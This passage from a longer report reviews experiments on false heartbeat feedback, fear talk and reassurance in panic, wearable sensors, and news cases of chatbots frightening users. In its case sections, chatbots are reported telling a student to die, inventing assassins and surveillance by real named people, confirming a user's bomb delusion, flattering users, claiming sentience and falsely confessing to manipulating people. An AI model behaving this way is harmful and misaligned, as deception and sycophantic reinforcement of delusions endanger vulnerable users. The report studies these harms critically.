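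Another difficulty is that Clark's model requires people to misread a sensation in their own body, and reading two words is not the same. The researchers reply that their patients reported some symptoms at the start, and that after years of panic the words alone should be enough to start the cycle. The first point is hard to assess because they did not track symptoms continuously or record anyone's heart rate. The second changes the model they were testing. They conclude that catastrophic thoughts have more to do with dreading an attack than with having one. A chatbot that discusses a user's actual symptoms comes closer to what Clark described than the word pairs did.

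### Frightening talk

In *Fear talk versus voluntary hyperventilation in agoraphobics and normals* (1989), Bass, Lelliott and Marks had people listen to what they called "fear talk" for five minutes. Eight of 23 patients with agoraphobia and panic disorder panicked, as did three of 18 people without these disorders. Of the experiments discussed here, this one is most like using an AI voice companion, and it is the only one in which several healthy people panicked.

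The bodily measurements make the result look weaker, because only two of the eight patients and one of the three controls showed marked physiological changes while they panicked. Some of the others may have used "panic" to mean strong fear, though attacks without much change in the body do occur, and a diagnosis rests on what people feel. With so few people, the difference between the groups could also easily be due to chance, and Bass and colleagues concluded that the patients did not react more strongly to the talk than the controls did. The patients did differ from the controls beforehand, with a resting heart rate of 92 beats a minute against 83.

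We cannot tell from these figures how much of the panic came from the talk itself and how much from sitting in a laboratory waiting to be frightened. The experiment also did not test a voice the listener knows, like the cloned voices criminals use in the cases described later.

A frightening cue can nevertheless speed up the heart without mentioning the heart. In *Modality of fear cues affects acoustic startle potentiation but not heart-rate response*, dental cues sped up the hearts of people with a dental phobia, while neutral cues slowed them. Both kinds of cue slowed the hearts of people without the phobia. The alarm theory depends on this kind of reaction, but the result also suggests that a message has to match what a particular person fears.

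### False heartbeats

False feedback means giving people a body reading that is not their own. The psychologist Stuart Valins introduced the method in 1966, in an experiment on attraction rather than fear. He showed men photographs of half-naked women and played sounds that the men believed were their own heartbeats. They rated a woman as more attractive if their heart had seemed to speed up when her photograph appeared. A comparison group heard the same sounds but believed they were meaningless noise. Valins concluded that people can base an emotion on what they believe their body is doing, even if they are wrong. Critics objected that the men may have guessed what he expected of them.

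Valins and Ray later reported that false heartbeats could make people less afraid of snakes, but another team could not replicate this, according to Ehlers, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) in *The influence of sham feedback on physiological processing during fear-driven stimulation*.

In the main experiment on panic, *Anxiety Induced by False Heart Rate Feedback in Patients with Panic Disorder* (1988), a different Ehlers, with Margraf and colleagues, recruited 25 patients who had panic attacks and 25 healthy people. Each sat alone in a soundproofed room and heard a tone with every beat of their heart. After some minutes, the experimenter secretly replaced the real rhythm with a machine-generated one, which then sped up sharply, as though the person's heart had begun to race. The researchers analysed results from the 19 patients and 16 healthy people who had not noticed the switch.

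Anxiety and skin conductance, which increases with sweating, rose only in the patients. The patients' heart rate and blood pressure also rose slightly, by amounts that could have been chance, while both fell in the healthy group. One patient reported thinking, "Oh no, I'm going to have a heart attack", which is almost word for word the misinterpretation in Clark's model. Healthy people more often wrote that the change had surprised them.

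One patient reported a panic attack to the experimenter, and the researchers later published her case separately. They had not expected a tone from a loudspeaker to cause panic, so they did not routinely ask the other patients about it. There may therefore have been more attacks, and the study can't be used to calculate a rate.

The experiment also bears on whether people must believe a message for it to frighten them, the point on which the cognitive model and the alarm theory differ most. Five patients noticed that the feedback was false. Their anxiety did not change, and their excitement fell a little. This favours the cognitive model, but five people are too few for a statistical test, and Ehlers and colleagues did not run one. Among the nine healthy people who noticed, anxiety rose by about one point out of ten. Two explained that they had briefly worried about whether the equipment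 was working.

Two things weaken the comparison between patients and healthy people. The patients were more anxious and had faster heart rates throughout the session, so healthy people might have reacted the same way from the same starting point. The instructions also included, for ethical reasons, a warning that the tasks might make people anxious, which patients may have taken more seriously. Ehlers and colleagues accept both points. They add that patients tend to take such warnings seriously in any situation, which seems right and would apply to a warning in an app too.

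Story and Craske (2008), in *Responses to false physiological feedback in individuals with panic attacks*, ran a similar test on people with high anxiety sensitivity and a history of panic attacks, and compared them with people low in anxiety. This time both groups reacted to the false heartbeat physically and emotionally, with similar heart rate responses. The high-risk group reported more symptoms of panic, and within that group, people who had more frequent attacks reacted more strongly. The study therefore supports the earlier finding that vulnerable people feel more fear, but not the claim that other people are unaffected.

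Clark's loop also requires fear to speed up the real heart, and the evidence for this step is the least convincing. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, 34 people received a false heartbeat while they waited for pain. Their real hearts beat more slowly when the false heartbeat was fast than when it was slow. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that the body would treat the false signal as its own and compensate for it. The difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, but it was in the opposite direction from what the loop requires. If the body compensates in this way, the loop will usually die out, which may be one reason why false feedback makes many people uneasy but few people panic.

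### Why people believe a false reading

Most people cannot check a reading against their own sensations. *Accurate heartbeat perception in panic disorder* reports that seven of 23 patients with panic disorder judged their heart rate accurately, compared with two of 21 healthy people and none of 16 patients with a mood disorder. Among everyone else, perceived heart rate was related to how aroused they were, not to their actual heart rate. A frightened person is therefore likely to feel that their heart is racing, and a high number on a display will seem to confirm the feeling. Even the accurate minority may not have much protection, since the people who noticed the trick in the experiment by Ehlers, Margraf and colleagues were no better than the rest at judging their heart rate.

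Ehlers, Grimmer and colleagues found that an exaggerated body reading can be more convincing than a true one. They played human screams, cheerful sounds and neutral sounds to 24 volunteers, who watched a circle that supposedly grew and shrank with their pupils. After each sound, the volunteers rated how well the circle matched what they felt in their bodies. With screams, they rated the true reading 66 out of 100, an exaggerated one 76 and an understated one 61. Exaggeration made no difference with cheerful or neutral sounds. The volunteers seem to have judged the circle partly by how strongly they thought a scream should affect them.

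Trust in the source probably matters too. *Beyond Mobile Apps* (Woodward, Kanjo and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 5,141 people aged 16 to 24 in which nearly two thirds said they would be comfortable receiving a diagnosis from a chatbot. The survey predates today's far more capable systems. Being comfortable receiving a diagnosis is different from believing it, but the result suggests many young people would not dismiss an alarming remark merely because a machine made it.

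### Warnings, reassurance and a sense of control

A nocebo effect is harm that arises because a person expects it, as when a patient who has read about a drug's side effects develops them after taking a sugar pill. The closest evidence of a nocebo effect in panic comes from challenge tests in which researchers varied what they told people beforehand.

Several early studies found that what people are told about a procedure affects how they react to it. Healthy volunteers reacted more strongly to an infusion of lactate if they had heard it would be especially unpleasant. In an experiment by van den Hout and Griez, people who inhaled carbon dioxide reported more tension or more relaxation, depending on which the researchers had predicted. Salkovskis and Clark found that volunteers who were led to see the effects of fast breathing as a sign of good psychological adjustment found the experience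 pleasant, while those led to see them as a risk of fainting did not. *Expectancy effects and hyperventilation as laboratory stressors*, by Ehlers, Margraf and Roth, likewise reports that a simple instruction strongly affected how both panic patients and healthy people responded to fast breathing.

Schmidt and Telch (1994), in *Role of Fear of Fear and Safety Information in Moderating the Effects*, asked 90 students to breathe fast for a short time. Half of them first heard which sensations to expect and that these were harmless and would soon pass. The other half heard only that they might feel something like an anxiety attack. While breathing fast, the students who had heard the safety information were less anxious, although the difference fell just short of the strict significance threshold Schmidt and Telch had set to allow for their many comparisons. Heart rate, sweating and skin temperature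 did not differ between the groups.

Surprisingly, while waiting for the breathing to begin, students who were afraid of bodily sensations and had heard the list reported more symptoms than any other group. Schmidt and Telch suspect that naming the sensations made these students apprehensive about them. This is effectively a nocebo effect, and it came from an accurate message that was meant kindly. The experiment is less clear about the benefit of reassurance, because the comparison group had heard a mention of anxiety attacks, which may have alarmed them and caused some of the difference between the groups.

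A sense of control also changes how people feel. Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996), in *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding to Caffeine*, gave caffeine to 72 students with no history of panic disorder. Half had very high anxiety sensitivity for their age group and half had very low. The researchers gave some students a supposed antidote to take if the effects became too unpleasant, and told the others that the effects would last for hours. Nobody took the antidote. Among the highly sensitive students, the average symptom score was 9.1 for those without the antidote and 3.6 for those who had it. Among the less sensitive students, the scores were 1.7 and 1.6.

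Full panic attacks did not follow the same pattern. Three students had one, all of them highly sensitive, and two of the three had the antidote beside them. Three attacks are too few to show whether control affects panic, but the results do show that a remark can change people's symptoms considerably without visibly changing how many of them panic.

Two experiments with carbon dioxide gave conflicting results on whether words can set off panic. Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989) told 20 panic patients that whenever a light was on, they could turn a dial to reduce the carbon dioxide they were inhaling. The light stayed on for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. The dial did nothing. Patients who believed they had no control reported more symptoms and catastrophic thoughts, and significantly more of them reported panic attacks.

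Welkowitz, Papp and colleagues (1999), in *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation*, ran a larger and more careful study with 37 panic patients and 16 healthy people. Each watched one of three videos, which gave basic instructions, extensive reassurance, or directions for using a dial that really worked. The interviewers who judged whether someone had panicked did not know which video that person had seen. The reassured patients felt less breathless at the lower of two CO2 concentrations, but panic rates were similar after all three videos. None of the healthy people panicked.

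Together, the two experiments suggest that beliefs reliably change how the sensations feel, but their effect on the number of attacks is unsettled. Welkowitz and colleagues conclude that the gas causes panic as a biological effect, whatever people believe about it. Their results do not support so strong a claim, because by their own calculation the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected.

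In all of these tests the volunteers had real bodily sensations, and the words only affected how they interpreted them. A user who has just climbed the stairs or drunk strong coffee also has a fast pulse, and a chatbot's remark would affect how they interpret it, much as the researchers' instructions did. Such moments may be brief. In *An experimental investigation of the relationship between physiological arousal, panic expectancy*, a study of 36 panic patients, fast breathing raised anxiety at once but had no effect on their anxiety during a walk soon afterwards.

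### Devices that show people their own bodies

Wristbands, rings and watches now give people readings all day that are supposed to be accurate. A few minutes of accurate feedback seems harmless. Ehlers, Margraf and colleagues found that patients did not become more anxious when they heard their real heartbeat, and Story and Craske also found that accurate feedback had little effect. Such feedback may even help in treatment. *Neuroanatomical substrates for the volitional regulation of heart rate* cites other researchers' reports that showing people their heart rate improved exposure therapy for phobias of animals and enclosed spaces.

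A smartwatch differs from these experiments in ways that could produce worry. People wear one for months, can check it whenever they feel uneasy, and may get an alert when a number looks unusual. The laboratory volunteers heard a steady, normal heartbeat with a researcher close by. When someone sees their pulse jump at two in the morning, the true reading looks just like the false one in the panic experiment. If the sensor has slipped, the reading is in effect unintentional false feedback.

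Feedback meant to reduce stress can also increase it. In the MoodWings study, people in a driving simulator wore a mechanical butterfly that moved its wings according to how stressed they were. Its designers hoped this early warning would help drivers calm down, but it could make them more stressed, even as they drove more safely. Becoming more alert and careful is not a harm, and stress while driving is much milder than panic. The finding still matters for apps that promise calm, because their designers cannot assume that telling people they are tense will relax them.

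False readings can also reduce anxiety. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a review of such devices, describes an experiment by Azevedo and colleagues in which people prepared to speak in public. Those who felt a vibration in the rhythm of a heartbeat slower than their own were less anxious and sweated less than those who felt no vibration. Because the comparison group felt nothing, a steady pulse of any speed might have had the same effect by soothing or distracting people. Ehlers, Grimmer and colleagues also report that false signals reduced people's bodily reactions within a single session, more so when the signals concerned sweating than the pupils.

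A faster false heartbeat does not always frighten people more. The same review describes volunteers who listened to an artificial heartbeat while they walked towards the edge of a flat roof, 20 metres up. Neither the speed nor the loudness of the heartbeat had much effect alone, but some combinations of the two made people more anxious than others, including one with a slow heartbeat.

Hänsel, Wilde and colleagues (2015) describe MOPET, a 2008 fitness app, in *Wearable Computing for Health and Fitness*. Its animated trainer gave spoken health and safety advice based on the user's heart rate and movement. The researchers note that such advice may have more influence if people believe it comes from a real trainer. The companion in Mara's invented case also combines body readings with a speaking character, but uses a language model instead of fixed phrases.

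### Closed loops

A closed loop is a system, such as a thermostat, that measures something, acts on it, and then measures again to decide what to do next. In a loop that responds to emotion, a sensor picks up signs of arousal, software estimates the person's state, and the device changes its output accordingly.

Zitz, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Calmables*, built a loop of this kind to help people relax. A ring measures the wearer's pulse and sends it to a phone, which controls a small infrared lamp in an earpiece. The phone first records the pulse at rest and works out its average, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which describes how much it normally varies. The earpiece begins to warm the ear when the pulse stays above this threshold:

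θ = μ + 3σ

If someone's resting pulse averages 70 and varies by 2, the warmth starts above 76. It stops only when the pulse has fallen 80% of the way back to the average, to 71.2. The gap between the two values keeps the lamp from flickering around a single threshold. The earpiece also shuts down if it gets too hot or loses its connection to the phone.

In a first trial with 18 people who had just taken a stress test, those with the warm earpiece rated their relaxation at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 2.8 for those with an identical-looking earpiece that stayed cold. Wearers could presumably tell whether their ears were warm, so expectation may explain part of the difference. The trial also did not compare warmth that followed the pulse with warmth that did not, so its results are not evidence that the loop itself helped.

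An adaptive horror game can use the same parts for the opposite purpose, making a scene more intense when the player's pulse shows that the scene is working or that the player is bored. Simpler games don't estimate emotion. Hänsel and colleagues mention *Zombies, Run!*, which plays the noises of pursuing zombies through a runner's headphones to make them run faster. Runners have chosen to be chased and can stop listening by taking the headphones off.

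Whether a device responds to rising arousal with something alarming or something soothing makes a great difference to the outcome. In the previous section's simple model of panic, *k* is the fraction of arousal that each round of fear passes on to the next, and a first jolt of size 1 grows to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or 2 if *k* is 0.5. If a device's alarming responses added 0.3 to *k*, the total would rise to 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5. If soothing responses took 0.3 away, it would fall to 1.25. A small change in *k* has the most effect on people whose own *k* is already high. The model simplifies how real bodies behave, and nobody has measured *k* for an app.

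A chatbot can form a feedback loop with a frightened user through text alone. It reads what the person types, adjusts its reply and then reads what they type next. Woodward and colleagues describe chatbots that could already estimate emotion from wording in 2019. A pulse reading would add a signal that users do not choose to send and may not know the system is using. None of the experiments on panic tested a loop like this, because they delivered a fixed message or a fixed false signal however the volunteer responded.

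### How well sensors read fear

Sensors measure arousal, and fear is only one of its causes. Woodward and colleagues list the usual signs of stress as less variation between heartbeats, cooler skin and more sweating. Exercise, caffeine and excitement can produce some of the same signs. Zitz and colleagues use heart rate as a control signal but do not consider it a reliable way to classify stress. Movement also distorts the readings, so the phone in their system grades the signal as good, fair, bad or unavailable and ignores readings in the two lowest grades. The designers of a device that commented on somebody's pulse would need to be at least this cautious.

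Heart rate is only a partial indicator of panic itself. *Vagal control of the heart decreases during increasing imminence of interoceptive threat* describes 18 attacks that researchers recorded as patients faced a situation they feared. On average, heart rate began to rise before the patient pressed a button to report the attack and kept rising afterwards, so a sensor might give a few seconds of warning. The signal is less consistent at home. Patients who wore a heart and activity monitor for six days reported 33 attacks, and their heart rate was clearly out of proportion to their activity in only 19 (58%). A system that relied on heart rate would have missed many of the other 14.

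Cameras can measure the pupils, which widen with arousal. Ehlers, Grimmer and colleagues did this with an eye-tracker, in a room with constant lighting, while the volunteers kept their heads on a chin rest. Even in these conditions, when the feedback was true, pupil size had a correlation of only 0.37 with how aroused people said the sounds made them. That would account for about 14% of the variation (0.37 squared), and with 24 people it could have been chance. A phone camera in a dim bedroom would face a harder task, because pupils also respond to light. A better camera would still not show whether a person with wide pupils had just heard screams or cheering crowds, which the researchers had picked because earlier listeners found both highly arousing. Voice analysis has a similar problem, since people may speak faster and higher out of terror or delight.

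Errors matter more when the event a device is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a wristband wrongly signals distress in 2% of ten-minute periods. A 16-hour day has 96 of these periods, so each wearer would get about two false alarms a day, and 1,000 wearers would get nearly 58,000 in a month. At the rate in the pooled international surveys, about 16 of those wearers would have a panic attack that month. A companion that remarked on every alarm would mostly tell calm people that something was wrong with them, and some of those people would have panic disorder.

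### How far the evidence reaches

Coincidence does not plausibly explain the attacks in these experiments. The patients in the false-heartbeat study had been averaging 3.5 attacks a week. At that rate, the chance of an attack in any given five minutes is about one in 600, so 23 such patients should have had almost none between them while they listened to someone talk, but Bass and colleagues counted eight. Something about the session brought on those attacks, whether the words, the voice or the dread of taking part.

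In people who already have panic attacks, information can probably raise anxiety within minutes and occasionally trigger a full attack. It is unknown how often this happens. Results range from none of 20 patients to about ten of 12, and the higher figure comes from the weaker study. People with high anxiety sensitivity but no panic disorder reported more symptoms when they felt they had no control, but very few panicked, and those few had also taken caffeine. In healthy people, the main evidence that words alone can trigger panic is the three attacks during fear talk, only one of which involved a marked physical change.

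A chatbot might have a stronger or a weaker effect than these experiments. Ehlers, Margraf and colleagues thought their patients had many reasons to feel safe, since they were in a hospital and machines were monitoring them. A person alone at night has neither reassurance. But the volunteers had come to a laboratory for research on anxiety, and many had heard that they might become anxious, which may have made a reaction more likely. A chatbot can also talk for hours and refer to the user's own symptoms, which a list of word pairs cannot do. Researchers have not measured how much difference that makes.

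## What frightening things have chatbots said to users, and who has answered for it?

Chatbots have told users to die, warned them that killers were on their way, and claimed to have been trying to break them. Journalists have documented several such cases, which resemble ordinary chatbot use more closely than any of the laboratory experiments do. They are weaker evidence about panic, because nobody measured heart rates or asked about symptoms, and the people involved described their fear in everyday words.

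### Gemini and the student

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for homework about the difficulties adults face as they age. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, one reply went off topic, called him "a waste of time and resources" and "a burden on society", and ended with a request that he die.

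His sister, Sumedha Reddy, who was sitting next to him, said they were both "thoroughly freaked out" and that she had wanted to throw all her devices out of the window. "I hadn't felt panic like that in a long time," she told CBS News. She is the only person in these cases who used the word "panic", though the message was not addressed to her. She didn't mention a pounding heart or trouble breathing, so she may have meant a bad fright. Clark's cognitive model would predict a fright, since the message insulted the student without suggesting that anything was wrong with his body.

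CBS News published a screenshot of what Gemini wrote, so the record of it is good. Google replied that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one had broken its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. The siblings thought this understated the danger to someone who read such a message alone and was already considering self-harm. "Non-sensical" fits if Google meant that the reply had nothing to do with the homework, but the meaning of the message was clear. Google did not explain where it came from.

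On the published facts, this looks like an accident. Nobody seems to have directed Gemini to frighten the student, and it is hard to see what reward would favour a single outburst in the middle of a homework session. Such accidents can still be frequent when a product has many users. If a chatbot gave 100 million replies a day and one in ten million were like this, ten people a day would receive one. Reddy said that people who understood the technology had told her this sort of thing "happens all the time". If a company knew that and took no precautions, frightening some users would be part of the product's design.

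### Ani and Adam Hourican

In August 2025, Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in his 50s from Northern Ireland, sat at his kitchen table at three in the morning with a knife and a hammer in front of him. He was waiting for a van full of people who he thought were coming to kill him. Ani, an animated character with a woman's voice in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had told him so over his phone. The BBC reported his story in 2026, and Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, republished the report.

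Hourican had downloaded Grok out of curiosity. He lived alone, and after his cat died he became "hooked" on talking to Ani, which seemed kind. He was soon using it for up to five hours a day, according to PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced someone it had become sentient*. Within days, Ani told him that it could feel and that xAI was watching them both. It claimed to have read the company's meeting logs and named the staff who had supposedly discussed him. Hourican searched for the names and found they belonged to real people. Ani also said a real company in Northern Ireland, which it named, was following him.

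These details persuaded him, but they were poor evidence that any meeting had taken place. A language model can easily produce the names of real executives and companies, because such names appear in its training texts or on the web.

Events outside the conversation then seemed to confirm the story. A large drone hovered over Hourican's house for two weeks, and he filmed it. His phone passcode stopped working. In *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself Because Assassins Are Coming*, Tangermann quotes Ani giving the drone's call sign, its altitude and its last position, 300 yards west of the house. "I'm telling you, they will kill you if you don't act now," Ani said. Hourican played a song to psych himself up, picked up the hammer and went outside, but the street was empty. He said later that if a van had been there, he would have smashed its front window.

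Hourican recorded many of the conversations and gave them to the BBC, so there is little doubt about what Ani said. His feelings are less certain because he described them months later. He plainly believed he was in mortal danger, but he did not report the symptoms of a panic attack, and getting psyched up for a fight suggests resolve as much as terror. His fear was also of something outside his body, and he could have attributed a pounding heart to the men in the van, so the cognitive model would predict ordinary fright more readily than panic.

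xAI did not respond to the BBC, so no company explanation exists to test. Luke Nicholls, a social psychologist at the City University of New York, offered one to the BBC. In fiction, the main character is usually at the centre of events, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may begin to treat the user's life as the plot of a novel. Nicholls had tested several models with simulated deluded users, a method discussed in a later section, and found Grok especially quick to start role-playing. It could "say terrifying things in the first message", he said.

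If Nicholls is right, Ani was imitating a thriller and could have frightened Hourican without anyone intending it. Training may also have rewarded dramatic replies that kept people talking, but only xAI has the records that could show this. The argument that xAI designed Ani to frighten people depends on what the company knew. It chose to build a character with a voice and a personality, which is not the same as choosing to frighten people. But by the time the BBC asked for comment, xAI had reason to know that Ani could frighten them. If xAI left Ani unchanged after that, it would be hard to call any later case like Hourican's an accident.

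### Taka and the bomb

The BBC report also describes a Japanese neurologist and father of three, whom it calls Taka. He began discussing his work with ChatGPT in April 2025 and came to believe he had invented a groundbreaking medical app. ChatGPT called him a "revolutionary thinker". By June he thought he could read minds.

One afternoon Taka's boss sent him home because he was behaving manically. On the train, Taka began to think there was a bomb in his backpack. He says ChatGPT confirmed this when he asked, and told him when he reached Tokyo Station to leave the bag in a toilet and alert the police. The police found nothing. His delusions continued after he stopped using ChatGPT. He believed that his relatives were about to be killed, and he attacked his wife and tried to rape her. Police arrested him, and he spent two months in hospital.

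The evidence for the train journey is mostly Taka's memory of a time when he was severely ill. He gave the BBC only some of his logs, which cover the conversation after he met the police but not the one about the bomb. In Taka's own account, he already suspected a bomb when he asked ChatGPT. Tangermann writes that ChatGPT convinced a user to leave a "bomb" at the station, which could suggest that the bomb was the chatbot's idea.

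OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called the incident "heartbreaking". It said it trains its models to recognise distress and calm conversations down, and that newer models do this well. Taka's wife, who read the conversations while he was in hospital, described ChatGPT as "a confidence engine" that "affirmed everything".

Her description suggests how reward could have played a part. If training favours replies that people like, and people like agreement, a model may learn to agree with whatever the user believes. Agreement flattered Taka in April but would have terrified him on the train. The fear would then be a by-product of rewarding agreement. It would count as designed in if the company knew about this effect and released the model anyway.

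The illness may also have come first. People in a manic state talk more, sleep less and feel brilliant, so mania could just as easily have caused the long conversations. The BBC reported that neither Taka nor Hourican had a history of delusions, mania or psychosis. This makes their cases more worrying, but it doesn't rule out a first episode that would have happened anyway.

### Eugene Torres and the confession

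Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. He later asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it with all his soul. ChatGPT answered that if he truly believed it, he would not fall. The New York Times reported the case in June 2025, and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI, reproduces the exchange. Retellings have made the case more extreme. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* describes ChatGPT as encouraging him to jump, but in the exchange Torres raised the idea and ChatGPT dangerously agreed with it.

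Torres came to suspect that ChatGPT was lying. "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth," he wrote, which sounds more angry than afraid. It replied, "You were supposed to break," and said that it had manipulated him and 12 other people. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT tells users to alert the media* recounts that it also urged him to expose the scheme to journalists. OpenAI told the Times that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce or amplify people's existing negative behaviour.

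ChatGPT's confession is much weaker evidence that it deliberately set out to hurt him than the same confession from a person would be. People usually know something about their own motives, and they rarely admit to cruel ones without a reason.

One reason ChatGPT confessed is that a model produces a likely continuation of the conversation. This conversation was about hidden realities, and Torres had accused ChatGPT and demanded the truth, which is the point in a film when the machine would confess. The confession also agreed with what Torres already suspected, and it was flattering, because ChatGPT told him he was the first to survive and demand reform.

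The confession also included claims that ChatGPT had little basis for making. A chatbot replying to one user does not normally have access to other users' conversations, so it had no information about how 12 strangers had fared. Nor does a model carry a record of what its training rewarded. It generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates other text, and they may be no more reliable than Ani's account of the meetings at xAI.

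A confession is weak evidence of a malicious aim if chatbots without that aim confess almost as often. Suppose that, under this kind of pressure, a chatbot trained to harm people psychologically would confess 60% of the time and a chatbot with no such aim would confess 50% of the time. A confession would then multiply the odds of a malicious aim by 60/50, or 1.2, so initial odds of 1 in 1,000 would rise to 1.2 in 1,000. The percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the second one by making the same accusation after hundreds of harmless conversations and counting the confessions.

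OpenAI's records would be better evidence of intent. They could show what the training rewarded, whether testers had reported similar conversations, and whether 12 other users had received similar messages. The confession is still evidence that ChatGPT could tell a troubled man it had tried to destroy him. Such a message might frighten someone badly whether or not it was true.

Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objects to the claim that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. He accepts that the Times showed ChatGPT feeding Torres's paranoia and delusions, but he sees "zero evidence" that it caused them. A single case can't prove that it did, since nobody knows what Torres would have believed that spring without ChatGPT. But feeding a delusion can be harmful in itself. A friend who tells a paranoid man that killers are outside makes him worse off, even if the paranoia began years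 ago.

### How common is this?

The BBC spoke to 14 people from six countries who had experienced delusions after using AI. Many had come to believe that someone was watching them and that they were in danger, and in several chat logs the chatbot had suggested or embellished the idea. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them psychologically, had collected 414 cases from 31 countries. Dividing those cases by the number of chatbot downloads, which had passed 900 million for ChatGPT alone by July 2025, would not give a rate of harm, because most people who have a frightening conversation have never heard of the group, and some who report one would have become ill anyway.

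#### The Stanford analysis

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what chatbots say in such cases. The researchers collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o, an older version of ChatGPT.

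There were too many messages to read closely, so the team wrote 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings", and had another language model apply them to each message. The chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in about 21%. A message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who are enjoying a conversation may be more likely both to flirt and to continue it.

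The analysis had no code for fear, so it cannot show how often a chatbot frightened someone or whether frightened people stayed longer, though the same method could have tested both. The closest evidence is in short summaries of each person's logs. Three of the 19 people felt that they were being watched. One of them also believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AI. This person wanted to kill OpenAI employees and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The chatbot persuaded a fourth person that they were in "danger" because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress. The summaries list emotional distress for two more.

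At most six of the 19 people therefore showed clear signs of fear or distress in these summaries. The most common themes were conscious AI and new pseudoscientific theories, with nine people each. Someone who thinks they have invented faster-than-light travel may be delighted rather than afraid, so these logs contain far more evidence of delusion than of acute fear.

Some of the percentages are also questionable. In a check of 280 randomly chosen items, the language model applied a code in 49 cases, but a majority of human readers agreed in only 19 of them. The readers thought a code applied in 25 cases overall, so the model applied codes about twice as often as they did. Accuracy varied between codes, so some percentages will be more accurate than this suggests and others less.

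The paper also contradicts itself in places. It says that chatbots encouraged or helped users who expressed violent thoughts in 33.3% of cases, but one passage gives 17%. The 17% may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Moore and colleagues repeat the higher figure in their online summary. For these messages, at least, two researchers read all 133 that the model had flagged as a user's violent thought, and they confirmed 82.

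The way participants entered the study is a larger problem for estimating frequency. Some answered a call for volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, some came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The researchers then left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so finding delusions in all 19 logs is not evidence of how common they are. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, and who may also receive a great deal of flattery. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes describe these 19 people and cannot be used to distinguish a delusional conversation from an ordinary one.

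#### The Danish health records

Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the health records of 53,974 people who had been in contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings in more than ten million notes, and found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Two of the psychiatrists read these notes and judged that 38 of the patients might have come to some harm from using a chatbot.

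The 38 patients were about 7 in every 10,000. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Anxiety was the main problem for fewer than five. Danish privacy rules prevented the team from giving an exact number or describing those cases, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them involved a panic attack. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

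The true number of patients with problems is probably higher, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search could find only what someone had written down. Panic would be especially easy to miss. Someone whose panic attack fades within an hour may go to an emergency department or see no doctor at all, whereas someone with a lasting delusion is much more likely to see a psychiatrist. The small number of recorded anxiety cases is therefore weak evidence that chatbots rarely cause panic.

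*New research*, Aarhus University's announcement of the study, makes stronger claims than the study. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard says in it that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions, and that it is risky for people with severe mental illness. According to the study, however, the notes are not evidence of cause, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without chatbots. The advice to be careful still seems sensible, since such patients lose little by following it. The announcement also reports a clear increase over time in notes about possible harm. But ChatGPT came out during the study period, so the number of notes would have risen as more patients used it, even if the risk to each user had stayed the same.

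*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the medical literature on patients' use of chatbots, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and decline, but not the primary cause.

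### What the courts have decided

Most of the court record consists of allegations. The best-known American case began in 2024, when a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, claiming that a chatbot had encouraged her 14-year-old son to take his own life. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. After that ruling, companies could not count on having such cases dismissed at the start. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury would decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

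Moore and colleagues note that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reported in September on a newer case alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

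A complaint sets out what the claimant's lawyers hope to prove. A judge who allows it to proceed assumes for the moment that the claimant's account is true, and decides only that those facts could amount to a legal wrong. Neither step establishes that a chatbot harmed anyone. None of these cases has produced a finding that a chatbot's words caused a panic attack.

### EU and state rules

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, nobody may sell or use a system that meets all of these conditions:

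- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
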